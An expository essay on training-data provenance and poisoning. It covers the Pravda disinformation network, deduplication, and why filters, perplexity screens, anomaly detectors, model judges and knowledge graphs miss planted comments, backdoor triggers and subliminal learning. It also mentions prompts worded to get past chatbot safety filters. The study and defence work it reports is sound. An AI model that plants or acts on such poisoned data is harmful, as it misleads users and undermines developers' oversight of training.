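Developers increasingly build on one another's datasets and have language models rewrite the text, so several parties may have handled a document before it is used for training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose training data came mostly from collections that NVIDIA and others had published. The paper promises an exact account of how much came from each source, and estimates that outsiders could reconstruct about 99% of the mixture. This is unusually open, but it mainly identifies the collection and not the person who wrote each page, much like a hadith chain that names only the last teacher.

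Provenance records matter more when a model has rewritten the training documents. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted claims survived such rewriting, while the original wording, which might have helped someone trace them, had changed. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, reports that its developers can no longer establish the cut-off date, filter settings or deduplication method for their web text. Their records also don't show whether rewritten documents replaced their sources in the training data or were added alongside them.

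Better records are possible, at least on a small scale. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes 934 documents that a model rewrote from scientific papers. For each document, the published record gives the original paper and its licence, the model that rewrote it, the date, the version of the instructions and the result of a check by another model. A reader can therefore compare any document with its source. The record also shows a weakness that the authors acknowledge, which is that 71% of the papers came from one collection and none from PubMed, a medical database they had meant to include. Keeping such a record for billions of web pages would be far more expensive, and the authors of most pages would still be unknown.

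### The Pravda network

The sites Bergmanis and colleagues blocked include the Pravda network, which VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed in February 2024. VIGINUM counted more than 190 sites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, later put the number at about 150 and reported that they mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the articles were meant for chatbots and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

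A network like this produces false corroboration. Carlini and colleagues suggested that developers might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. But someone who runs 150 sites can meet that requirement alone. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* calls the Pravda sites "seemingly independent". Two hadith chains can likewise look independent although both depend on the same man.

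Whether the network has influenced language models is disputed. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had worded some of them to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that mentioned a claim only to call it disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The citations came from narrowly worded prompts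 about stories that other media had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the main cause was "data voids" (subjects with little reliable information) rather than grooming.

They make a good case that ordinary users rarely see these claims, but a weaker case against grooming. If a network invents a story about a secret laboratory, no one else will have written about it, so the network both creates the void and fills it. We might therefore expect citations to be concentrated in obscure subjects under either explanation. The 5% is also less reliable than 416 answers would suggest, because those answers came from the same 13 prompts, each asked 32 times.

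The results of later audits depend heavily on the questions asked. In July 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reported a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 chatbot answers, about one in six of which supported claims from a different Russian organisation. The Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites, deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two current models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Because the studies asked about different things, their figures do not show that chatbots are getting worse.

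None of these figures isolates the effect of training data. Chatbots can search the web while they answer, so one that cites a Pravda page may have just found it through search. NewsGuard's summary refers to "retrieved data". To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to turn search off, or train one model with the articles and one without, as Tian and Rizoiu did with the posts about arson.

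There is better evidence that somebody wants to influence models. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions, and InternetUA (2026) summarised Bloomberg's report. The documents describe plans for sites that resemble Wikipedia and for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. This operation is separate from Pravda, and the plans do not show that the method works.

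### Counting independent sources

If 150 sites publish the same article, a developer should count it as one source. Software that detects near-duplicates can help. It usually cuts each text into overlapping runs of words and divides the number of runs two texts share by the number of different runs in both together. Here is an invented example, using runs of three words:

| Site | Text | Similarity to the first text |
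|---|---|---|
| First | The minister sold the old bridge to a foreign bank. | |
| Second | The minister sold the old bridge to a foreign company. | 7 of 9 runs (78%) |
| Third | A bank from abroad has bought the old bridge from the minister. | 1 of 17 runs (6%) |

At a 50% threshold, the software would treat the first two as copies and the third as a separate source, although all three could come from the same press office.

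Comparing every pair of documents is impossible for a large corpus. The Olmo 3 developers began their search for near-copies with 12.8 billion documents, which make about 80 billion billion pairs. They used a shortcut called MinHash, which gives every run of words a random-looking number and records the smallest number in each document. The smallest number in two documents combined is equally likely to belong to any of their runs, so the chance that both documents have it equals their similarity. For the first two sites, that chance is 7/9, so about 78 should match if the software repeats this with 100 different sets of numbers. The software can then compare in full only those documents whose smallest numbers often match.

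Even this was too much to do at once, so the developers divided the corpus into 32 parts and looked for near-copies only within each part, which would miss near-copies in different parts. Bergmanis and colleagues used a different tool on most of their languages. They had too much English text to run it on, so for English they relied on whatever the original collectors had removed.

Rewording is a more serious problem, and even small changes can make a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace, a system that traces text to its source by looking for exact matches, on pieces of computer code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces, but on those longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method, because each new name interrupted the match.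 A propagandist with a language model can change far more than the names in an article, or translate it, and the Pravda network already publishes in many languages.

Software can also compare meanings by turning each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) that is similar for passages on similar subjects. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to look for test questions in Olmo 3's training data, but processed only 1% of the pretraining text. Embeddings might well connect the third sentence about the bridge with the other two. They would also connect it with an honest report by a journalist who had visited the bridge, because the report would mean much the same thing.

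Two pages with near-identical wording probably share a source, but different wording is poor evidence that they do not, as Little argued against Motzki over the hadith of Abu Qatada's cat. Finding copies also does not show who is behind them. A hundred sites may carry the same article because they subscribe to the same news agency or because they have the same owner, and someone has to investigate the sites to find out which, as VIGINUM did.

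## Content screens for training data: how they work and what they miss

No developer can investigate the owners of every site in a web crawl as VIGINUM investigated the Pravda network, and most pages have no signature to check. But a program can process the text of any document, so a content screen can apply the same standard to the Swedish rabbit breeder's page and a newspaper's without any record of where either came from.

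A content screen may also catch a bad document from a good source, such as a false edit to Wikipedia. Al-Jubba'i made much the same argument for judging hadiths by their text.

Developers have another argument that hadith critics could not use, because the text of a hadith may contain no trace of who said it. A language model learns only from text, so a planted document can affect it only through its words, and the evidence must be somewhere in the text.

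Nobody can work out from a document exactly how it will change a model, so content screens measure something simpler. A screen may count a page's symbols, compare it with examples of good writing, or calculate how predictable its words are or how much it differs from other documents. It may also use another model to assess the page, or check the page's claims against a database. A planted document gets through if it is ordinary in whichever respect the screen measures.

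### Filters and planted comments

Rule-based filters mostly count things, while quality classifiers measure whether a page looks more like examples of good text or bad text. The classifier used for Olmo 3 is a small program of a type called fastText, which in effect gives every word a weight and averages the weights. A word raises a page's score if it was common in the good examples and lowers it if it was common in the bad ones. Developers keep the page if its score is above a threshold for its topic.

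Graf and colleagues measured how often a planted web comment would get through such filters. They used saved copies of pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced existing comments with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the software published for Olmo 3's data. Each percentage below is a share of the pages that reached that stage.

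| Stage | What decides the result | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Comment section | Whether the page has comments | 3.4% of 181,857 pages |
| Text extraction | Whether the software keeps the comment as part of the main text | 71.9% |
| Rules | Blocklists, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Language | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% |
| Quality | Resemblance to the good examples | 47.1% |

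The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). Multiplying that by the rates for the first two stages gives 0.13%, so a comment that someone tries to plant on a randomly chosen page has about a 1 in 750 chance of reaching the training data.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. The comparison is a little unfair, because an attacker would have to comment on every page that accepts comments to reach that total. The estimate may also be too high. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% had forms open to people without an account, and moderators would presumably delete some of the comments. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have defences against automated posting that a saved page would not show. Other developers' filters could give quite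 different results.

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates. As a screen for planted comments, the filters therefore have a recall of 94.5% and a false-alarm rate of 92.8%, which is little better than discarding 93% of these pages at random.

The filters probably pass these pages because they score each page as a whole, and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages. In one test, a planted comment stated that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page passed with a quality score almost 300 times the threshold for its topic.

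A filter that barely responds to a comment can't do much to stop it, but an attacker also gains little by rewriting the comment. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, telling it each time which earlier attempts had passed, and the comments did not survive significantly more often.

Whether text reaches the training data can depend more on where it sits on a page than on what it says. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text adverts, because advertising networks supply the advert only after a visitor's browser has opened the page. A false claim in such an advert would therefore not reach the training data, however well written.

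Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments before filtering, or filter them separately from the article above them. Either would probably help, but the developer would first have to identify which parts of a page came from visitors. This is a simple kind of information about origin, and the page's code often reveals it.

### What rewriting removes

Having a language model rewrite web pages could work as a screen if it destroyed whatever an attacker had planted, although developers don't rewrite pages for that purpose. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed every filter. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked whether any of the planted material remained.

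| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters following a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition following a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to an unsafe answer | 6.7% |
| The unsafe answer itself | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting was very effective against odd strings, and other triggers survived no more often than the one in the table. Most of the biased claims survived, because a paraphrase is supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning. The rewritten claims might also be harder to catch with a screen that tests wording, since they now read like an encyclopaedia.

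### Effects on trained models

A planted comment that survives filtering may still have no effect. To test this, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on text containing comments that favoured one company over its competitor: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They then tested each model on 20 questions per pair of companies, which they had kept out of training. They used pairs of answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded which answer the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would assign a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's chosen company about half the time.

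They also gave each model instruction tuning, the later training in which a model learns to answer questions and follow requests. The tuning data contained no planted text. These are the percentages of cases in which the models preferred the attacker's choice, when planted text made up none, 0.001% or 0.1% of the original training text:

| Parameters | Before tuning: none | 0.001% | 0.1% | After tuning: none | 0.001% | 0.1% |
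|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3 | 58.3 | 73.9 | 56.5 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| 150 million | 53.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| 260 million | 53.3 | 59.8 | 73.0 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| 709 million | 52.1 | 63.2 | 72.9 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 54.0 |

Before tuning, the higher dose moved models of every size by about 20 percentage points. The lower dose had more effect on larger models, moving the smallest by 3 points and the largest by 11. Model size may not by itself explain this difference, because Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest received 20 times as much text as the smallest. A dose of 0.001% came to roughly 520,000 planted tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest.

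Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the higher dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its original shift and the largest about 14%. The planted text was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily look for. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the text looked more natural and worked just as well before tuning. After tuning, however, it had no measurable effect on the largest model.

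This is fairly reassuring, because the public mostly uses instruction-tuned models. However, 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a mild preference for Boeing is not a backdoor. Tuning may not remove every kind of poison from a model hundreds of times larger.

### Perplexity

A perplexity filter needs a language model but no examples of poison. The model processes the text one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time) and gives a probability for each word that comes next. If the actual words had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

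perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a language model assigns the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, so the sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Four random strings, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would have a perplexity of 1,000. A filter that rejects text with high perplexity should therefore catch gibberish, but also poems, price lists and genuine writing with spelling mistakes.

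It works much less well against fluent poisoned text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied programs that search the web and write reports. They took 300 snippets of text by ordinary web users, added a short planted recommendation to each, and compared them with 300 clean snippets of the same length. They scored each snippet by its perplexity according to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by how far down GPT-2's list of guesses each actual word came, and with Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text that compares the predictions of two models.

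The results are summarised using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the screen rates a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect screen has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.

| Measure | Average for honest snippets | Average for planted snippets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity (apparently on a logarithmic scale) | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
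| Rank of each word among GPT-2's guesses (logarithmic) | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

Every AUROC was below 0.68, which is poor. The planted snippets also had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, so a filter that rejected surprising text would tend to keep the planted snippets and discard the genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that perplexity filters suit older attacks, in which a program searches for a string of characters that has the desired effect and usually finds a nonsensical one, whereas their planted recommendations were ordinary persuasive sentences.

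A developer could reverse the filter and reject text that is too fluent, but the scores of planted and genuine snippets overlap a great deal. If the scores follow bell curves with the spreads that Zhang and colleagues report, a threshold that rejects only half the planted snippets would still reject about 31% of the genuine ones. Rejecting fluent text would also work against the quality classifier, which is meant to select well-written pages.

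These snippets came from search results, not from a pretraining corpus. A newer model than GPT-2 might separate them better, but it would still be measuring how predictable the words are, and false statements can be as predictable as true ones.

### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector looks for documents that differ from the rest of the collection. It typically turns each text into an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together, and flags the texts furthest from the ordinary ones. The developer does not need to know what poisoned documents look like, as long as they are unusual.

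Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three such detectors on a small collection of mathematics questions and answers, with 5,040 honest examples and 100 planted ones. The planted examples were meant to make a model reveal questions other people had contributed, and they worked. In one model, the share of other people's questions that an outsider could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

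The researchers ran each detector on the questions alone, on the answers alone and on both together, flagging the most unusual 2% each time. They also asked a language model to judge every example, which made ten settings. They write that most of these caught no planted examples, but by their own figures five of the ten caught some. The most successful was the CVDD detector applied to the answers. It caught 39% of the planted examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were planted. Another detector, applied to the questions, caught 40% of the planted examples, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were planted.

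Planted mathematics problems do not stand out among other mathematics problems. Anomalies would probably be even harder to find in a web crawl, which contains recipes, court judgments and arguments about football, so a document would have to be very strange to differ from all of them. Strange documents are also usually not planted. If a corpus had only one page about repairing a particular make of accordion, that page would be an anomaly, but a developer would want to keep it.

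These detectors were also tested in favourable conditions. The researchers set them to flag 2% of the examples because they knew that about 2% were planted. A real developer would have to guess the proportion, and would probably guess much lower for a web corpus.

### Model judges

A developer can also use a language model as a judge, giving it a document and a list of questions, such as whether the document is accurate or safe, and keeping or discarding the document based on the answers. This is the closest automatic equivalent of a critic who reads a hadith and objects to its meaning, because the model can respond to what a sentence claims as well as how it is written.

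In Furukawa and Oprea's test, however, the judge caught only 4% of the planted examples. Fewer than 2% of the examples it rejected were planted, about the same proportion as in a random selection. The researchers had asked it whether each example suited the task, answered the question, was safe, protected private information and respected the model's safeguards. A planted mathematics problem with a proper answer could meet all these criteria. The judge may have applied them correctly and still missed the planted examples, because the harm lay in what the examples would teach a model rather than in anything written in them.

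A judge would probably do better at spotting that gravity exists in Australia. But it can only recognise an error if it has learned the relevant fact, and it may have learned that fact from the same web the developer is trying to clean.

The computation that screening requires is another problem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that judging every page their research programs retrieved would increase the programs' calls to a language model by 33% to 61%, while judging only pages written by users would increase them by 7% to 11%. Judging Olmo 3's web documents separately would take 9.7 billion calls, one for each document.

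A smaller classifier trained to recognise poison would need less computing power. Zhang and colleagues see three obstacles: nobody has a good set of labelled examples, attackers would change their style after each update, and the classifier would reject comments from honest people who recommend a product. The lack of examples is perhaps the most serious. Ibn al-Qayyim could generalise from forgeries that earlier critics had condemned, but no comparable collection of planted web comments exists.

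### Checking claims against a knowledge base

A screen can look claims up in a knowledge graph instead of relying on a model's memory. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as two things joined by a relationship, such as "aspirin relieves pain". Software extracts the claims from a text, puts them into the same form, searches the graph for them and flags any it cannot find.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a graph of medical knowledge in this way. They first replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a copy of The Pile, a public training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well on standard tests of medical ability as models trained on the original data.

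Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes more figures from the study. In one experiment, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, generated for five dollars, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The headline's claim that "the whole thing becomes compromised" considerably exaggerates a 4.8% increase, though the increase is large for the price.

Alber and colleagues' screen caught 91.9% of harmful content in what the models wrote. They did not apply it to the documents the models had learned from, so the figure is not the recall of a filter for training data. NYU Langone, the hospital system of one of the researchers, likewise describes the screen as a way to monitor a model's output. The screen was meant to keep the effects of poisoned training data from reaching users, and it left that data in place.

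The researchers also report an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are bad:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a recall of 91.9%, this works out at a precision of about 80%. Roughly one flagged item in five was therefore harmless.

Checking the model's output avoids screening billions of documents, and it can catch a false statement whether the model learned it from a planted article or an honest mistake, or made it up. But somebody has to keep the screen running for as long as the model is in use. A hospital might do that, but someone running a downloaded model at home probably would not.

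A developer could also use a knowledge graph to screen training documents, but it probably wouldn't reach 91.9% there. Answers to medical questions tend to make direct claims, while web pages also contain jokes, speculation and quotations that the writer disagrees with. A page that refutes a myth about vaccines has to state the myth, so a screen that looked up each sentence separately might reject that page along with the pages that spread the myth.

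A lookup can also miss documents that mislead without stating anything false. If a leaflet listed every known side effect of a drug but left out that most of them are extremely rare, each claim would still match the graph. The planted mathematics problems would also pass, because the mathematics was correct.

Al-Khatib's rule that a report must not contradict the Quran or an established practice has the same basic form, because it compares a text with something the critic already accepts. Screening against a knowledge graph in this way is much stricter, because it also rejects claims that are merely absent from the graph. A genuine discovery would fail until someone updated the graph.

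### Subliminal learning

All these screens look for features that a reader could in principle point to in a document. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated with number sequences, leaves no such features.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes the usual experiment, which involves two copies of the same model:

1. The researchers tell one copy, the teacher, that it loves cats.
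2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and the marks between them.
4. They train the other copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The third step is a content screen stricter than any developer could use on the web, because it lets no words through. In a version of the experiment that used wolves instead of cats, the student named the animal in 50% of its replies after training, up from 9% before.

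The effect can be fragile. The 50% figure applied when the questions came with the standard opening instruction used in the student's training, which identified it as a model called Qwen. Without that instruction, the figure fell to 13%. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at all. The researchers had used LoRA, which trains a small added component rather than the whole model. Transfer was weak when this component was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

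LoRA may make transfer easier in some settings, but it is not necessary. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that the usual method, which gives the teacher its trait through an instruction, worked in only one of the four models they tried. When they instead adjusted the teacher's internal activity directly, the trait passed to the student in all four models, including when they trained the whole student without LoRA.

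Cloud and colleagues had found transfer only between models that were the same or closely matched. That would limit the danger considerably, because text on the web comes from many different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this limit with small models whose history they knew. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more than any control did, and the median increase among those students in the probability of naming it. The first five rows are for the Pythia family of models, and the last is for Pythia paired with OLMo.

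| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting values, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting values and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

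Transfer between different models is therefore real but usually weak. In the last row, 14% of students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely have produced more than about 4%. The typical increase was only 2.5 points, and that figure excludes the 86% of students that did not beat every control. A few pairs did much better. The largest increase between Pythia models with different starting values and a different order of text was 61 points. Tang and colleagues note that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

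They also investigated how numbers could carry a preference by counting how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number. They then made new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions, so that no number depended on the one before it. The random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers had shuffled the numbers in larger models and found that most of the effect vanished, so order evidently matters more in those models.

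Suppose that a teacher model with a preference for wolves writes 347 in 3% of its lists, and an ordinary model writes it in 2%. A developer could not reject a list for containing 347, because ordinary models write it too. The evidence is in the text, as the argument for content screens requires, but it appears only when the collection is examined as a whole. A developer with a clean collection for comparison could look for the difference in proportions, but would then have to discard the whole batch or try to correct it.

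The students in these experiments learned only from their teacher's output. A web crawl mixes text from many models and people, which would presumably dilute any such signal, and a liking for wolves is harmless. It is therefore hard to tell how much subliminal learning matters in pretraining. The danger is clearer when a developer trains one model mainly on text from another, which is common in the later stages of training.

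Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a poison that survived all eleven of the data-level defences they tested.

### Which screens can detect which documents

The four kinds of suspect document give a screen different things to detect.

| Screen | False claim | Trigger | Hidden signal | True but machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and quality filters | Only if badly written | If it brings symbols or repetition | No | Only if thin or repetitive |
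| Perplexity | No, if fluent | If the text is garbled | No | Weakly, because it is often fluent |
| Anomaly detector | Only if the document is unusual | Sometimes | Not from one document | Seldom |
| Model judge | If the judge has learned the fact | If the string looks out of place | No | Nothing false to object to |
| Knowledge base | If it covers the subject | No, unless the text also makes a false claim | No | Passes, if it covers the subject |

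Most of the cells for triggers and machine-written text are inferences from what each screen measures, because few of the tests above covered them directly. Rewriting had the strongest result against triggers, destroying more than 93% of those that Graf and colleagues planted. Souly and colleagues' backdoor taught models to produce gibberish, so a perplexity filter might well catch documents of that kind. But a trigger could also be an ordinary phrase in an ordinary sentence, which neither perplexity nor a knowledge base would give a developer any reason to reject.

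The screens differ most in how they handle false claims, because a competent liar can write normally and only screens that use a judge or a knowledge base check what a document claims. To reject the post about the 180 arsonists, a screen would need access to what the police had actually said.

To detect a hidden signal, a developer has to compare whole collections or know which model wrote the text. An accurate machine-written page, such as the dentist's page of opening hours, should pass every screen in the table. To remove it anyway, a developer needs a detector of machine writing, which tries to infer a document's origin from its style.

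## Can a document's origin be read from its text?

Detecting machine-written text involves inferring something about the author from the writing. Early hadith critics made a similar inference when they judged a transmitter by the reports he passed on.

### Transmitters judged by their reports

When a student asked Ibn Ma'in, a ninth-century critic, why he considered Abbas ibn al-Fadl unreliable, Ibn Ma'in cited a hadith Abbas had transmitted rather than his character or memory. In the hadith, the Prophet predicts that a certain thing will happen in a certain year, and Ibn Ma'in said it had no basis. Similarly, in his entry on Hashraj ibn Nubata, al-Bukhari objected to a hadith Hashraj had transmitted in which the Prophet names the first three caliphs in advance, because Umar and Ali had both said the Prophet appointed no successor. According to Brown, Ibn Adi often wrote that a man's questionable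 hadiths "demonstrate that he is unreliable".

This looks circular. Critics judge a transmitter unreliable because he passed on a bad report, which then gives them a reason to reject his other reports, including ones nobody would otherwise have objected to.

It is reasonable to trust a transmitter less after finding an error in one of his reports. Suppose that 90% of transmitters are careful and get 1% of their reports wrong, while the other 10% are careless and get 20% wrong. If a critic checks one report from an unfamiliar transmitter and finds it wrong, the probability that the transmitter is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance that his next report is wrong rises from about 3% to about 14%. The next report is still probably correct, so a critic who rejects everything from him will lose far more correct reports than wrong ones. Ibn Mahdi, an eighth-century critic, defended transmitters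 who made errors but were mostly right. If critics abandoned them, he said, "all the people's hadiths would disappear".

The calculation assumes that the critic was right about the first report. If he checked it against what the teacher's other students transmitted, his evidence came from outside the report and his reasoning was not circular. Ibn Adi mostly worked this way, and Brown notes that he often reversed an earlier critic's bad rating of a transmitter because other people had transmitted the same things.

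The circularity is harder to avoid when the critic objected to a report's meaning. Ibn Hibban used the report about the gold tooth as evidence against its transmitter, Aban ibn Sufyan. If al-Dhahabi and Ibn Hajar were right that the ban on gold did not cover false teeth, this evidence against Aban rested on Ibn Hibban's own mistake. Abbas's case is less clear, because "no basis" could mean that Ibn Ma'in knew of no other source or that he distrusted dated predictions, as Ibn al-Qayyim later did.

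Comparison with other students has a weakness too, because critics sometimes trusted a transmitter with a good record even when nobody else confirmed his report. Brown compares this to a reporter who checks a source's first few tips and later runs a story on the source's word alone. A patient forger could pass on genuine hadiths for years before adding one of his own. Agreement between transmitters can also be a sign of copying. Ibn Adi hinted that one transmitter of the hadith about sneezing had stolen it from another.

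Hadith critics said that only long experience with hadiths taught a person to judge them. In *The Origins of Early Sunni Hadith Criticism, Part 2*, Little (2022) reports that Goldziher concluded their decisions were ultimately a matter of taste. Some detectors of machine-written text learn something similar from large numbers of examples, but researchers can measure how often a detector is wrong.

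### How detectors work

The simplest detectors use perplexity. A language model tends to choose probable words, so its writing is usually less surprising than a person's. But the subject also affects how surprising a text is. Binoculars, the detector that compares two models, tries to allow for this. It measures how surprising the actual words are to one model, then divides by how surprising that model's predictions are to a second model at the same points in the text. These invented figures give the average surprise per word in bits:

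| Text | Actual words | One model's predictions, to the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's thank-you letter | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| A machine-written essay on accordion repair | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The essay looks more human than the letter if we judge by perplexity alone. The ratio corrects this because the essay is less surprising than we would expect given its subject.

A trained classifier learns from texts whose authorship is already known. The open version of Pangram, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used, is a small language model trained further on human, AI-edited and AI-generated examples. Such classifiers can fail on writing unlike their training examples. *WaveDetect* (2026) tests an older classifier, based on the RoBERTa model, on text from several versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its average AUROC was 0.31, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it tended to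 rate the AI-generated text as more human than text written by people.

Readers can now also just ask a general-purpose model where a document came from. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a document and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o (2024) got both right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 59%, and the best current models 91%.

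A developer can watermark a model's text as the model generates it. In one well-known design, a secret key and the previous word are used to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, green and red, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Someone who does not know the key will use green words about half the time. In 200 words we would expect 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text with 140 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million times. The false-alarm rate can therefore be calculated without estimating it from sample texts.

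Rewriting weakens a watermark. A word's colour depends on the word before it, so if someone replaces half of those 200 words at random, only a quarter of the pairs survive, and the expected number of green words falls from 140 to 110. About one unmarked text in eleven would have at least that many. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also leave the watermark out. A missing watermark, like a missing signature, is therefore very weak evidence of where a text came from.

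### How often detectors are wrong

The best detectors now make few mistakes on ordinary, unaltered English text. Desai and colleagues collected 9,687 English documents that they could trust were written by people. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none of them as machine-written, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Both caught about 97% of fully machine-written texts. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a set of new texts from recent models.

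A detector that raises no false alarms in 9,687 documents could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.03%, which would mean wrongly flagging roughly 3 million of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents. Cost is probably a bigger obstacle. At the prices Desai and colleagues give, checking 9.7 billion documents of average length would cost about $260 million with GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.6 billion with Pangram.

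Documents that are partly a person's work and partly a machine's are harder to classify. Desai and colleagues ran every model on a sample of 860 documents. The table gives the percentage of documents for which each detector correctly identified who wrote the prose. ProseLens is another trained detector, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best downloadable model.

| Ideas | Prose | Claude Fable 5.2 | Pangram 4.1 | ProseLens | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
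|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 |
| AI | Human | 100 | 96 | 100 | 76 |
| AI | AI | 96.5 | 96.5 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| Human | AI | 81.2 | Not scored | 48.2 | 61.9 |

The last row is a demanding test because it counts human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all. Pangram uses a looser definition, so the researchers did not score it. In the lightest version of one dataset, the model changed a median of only 2% of the words, so a detector that passes such a page as human is arguably right.

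People can also disguise machine-written text. *NormDetect* (2026) describes reviews in which someone has swapped ordinary letters for look-alikes, which breaks familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. Software can change the letters back, but attacks such as paraphrasing leave no swapped letters to restore. Under those attacks, the detector missed half of the machine-written text when set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

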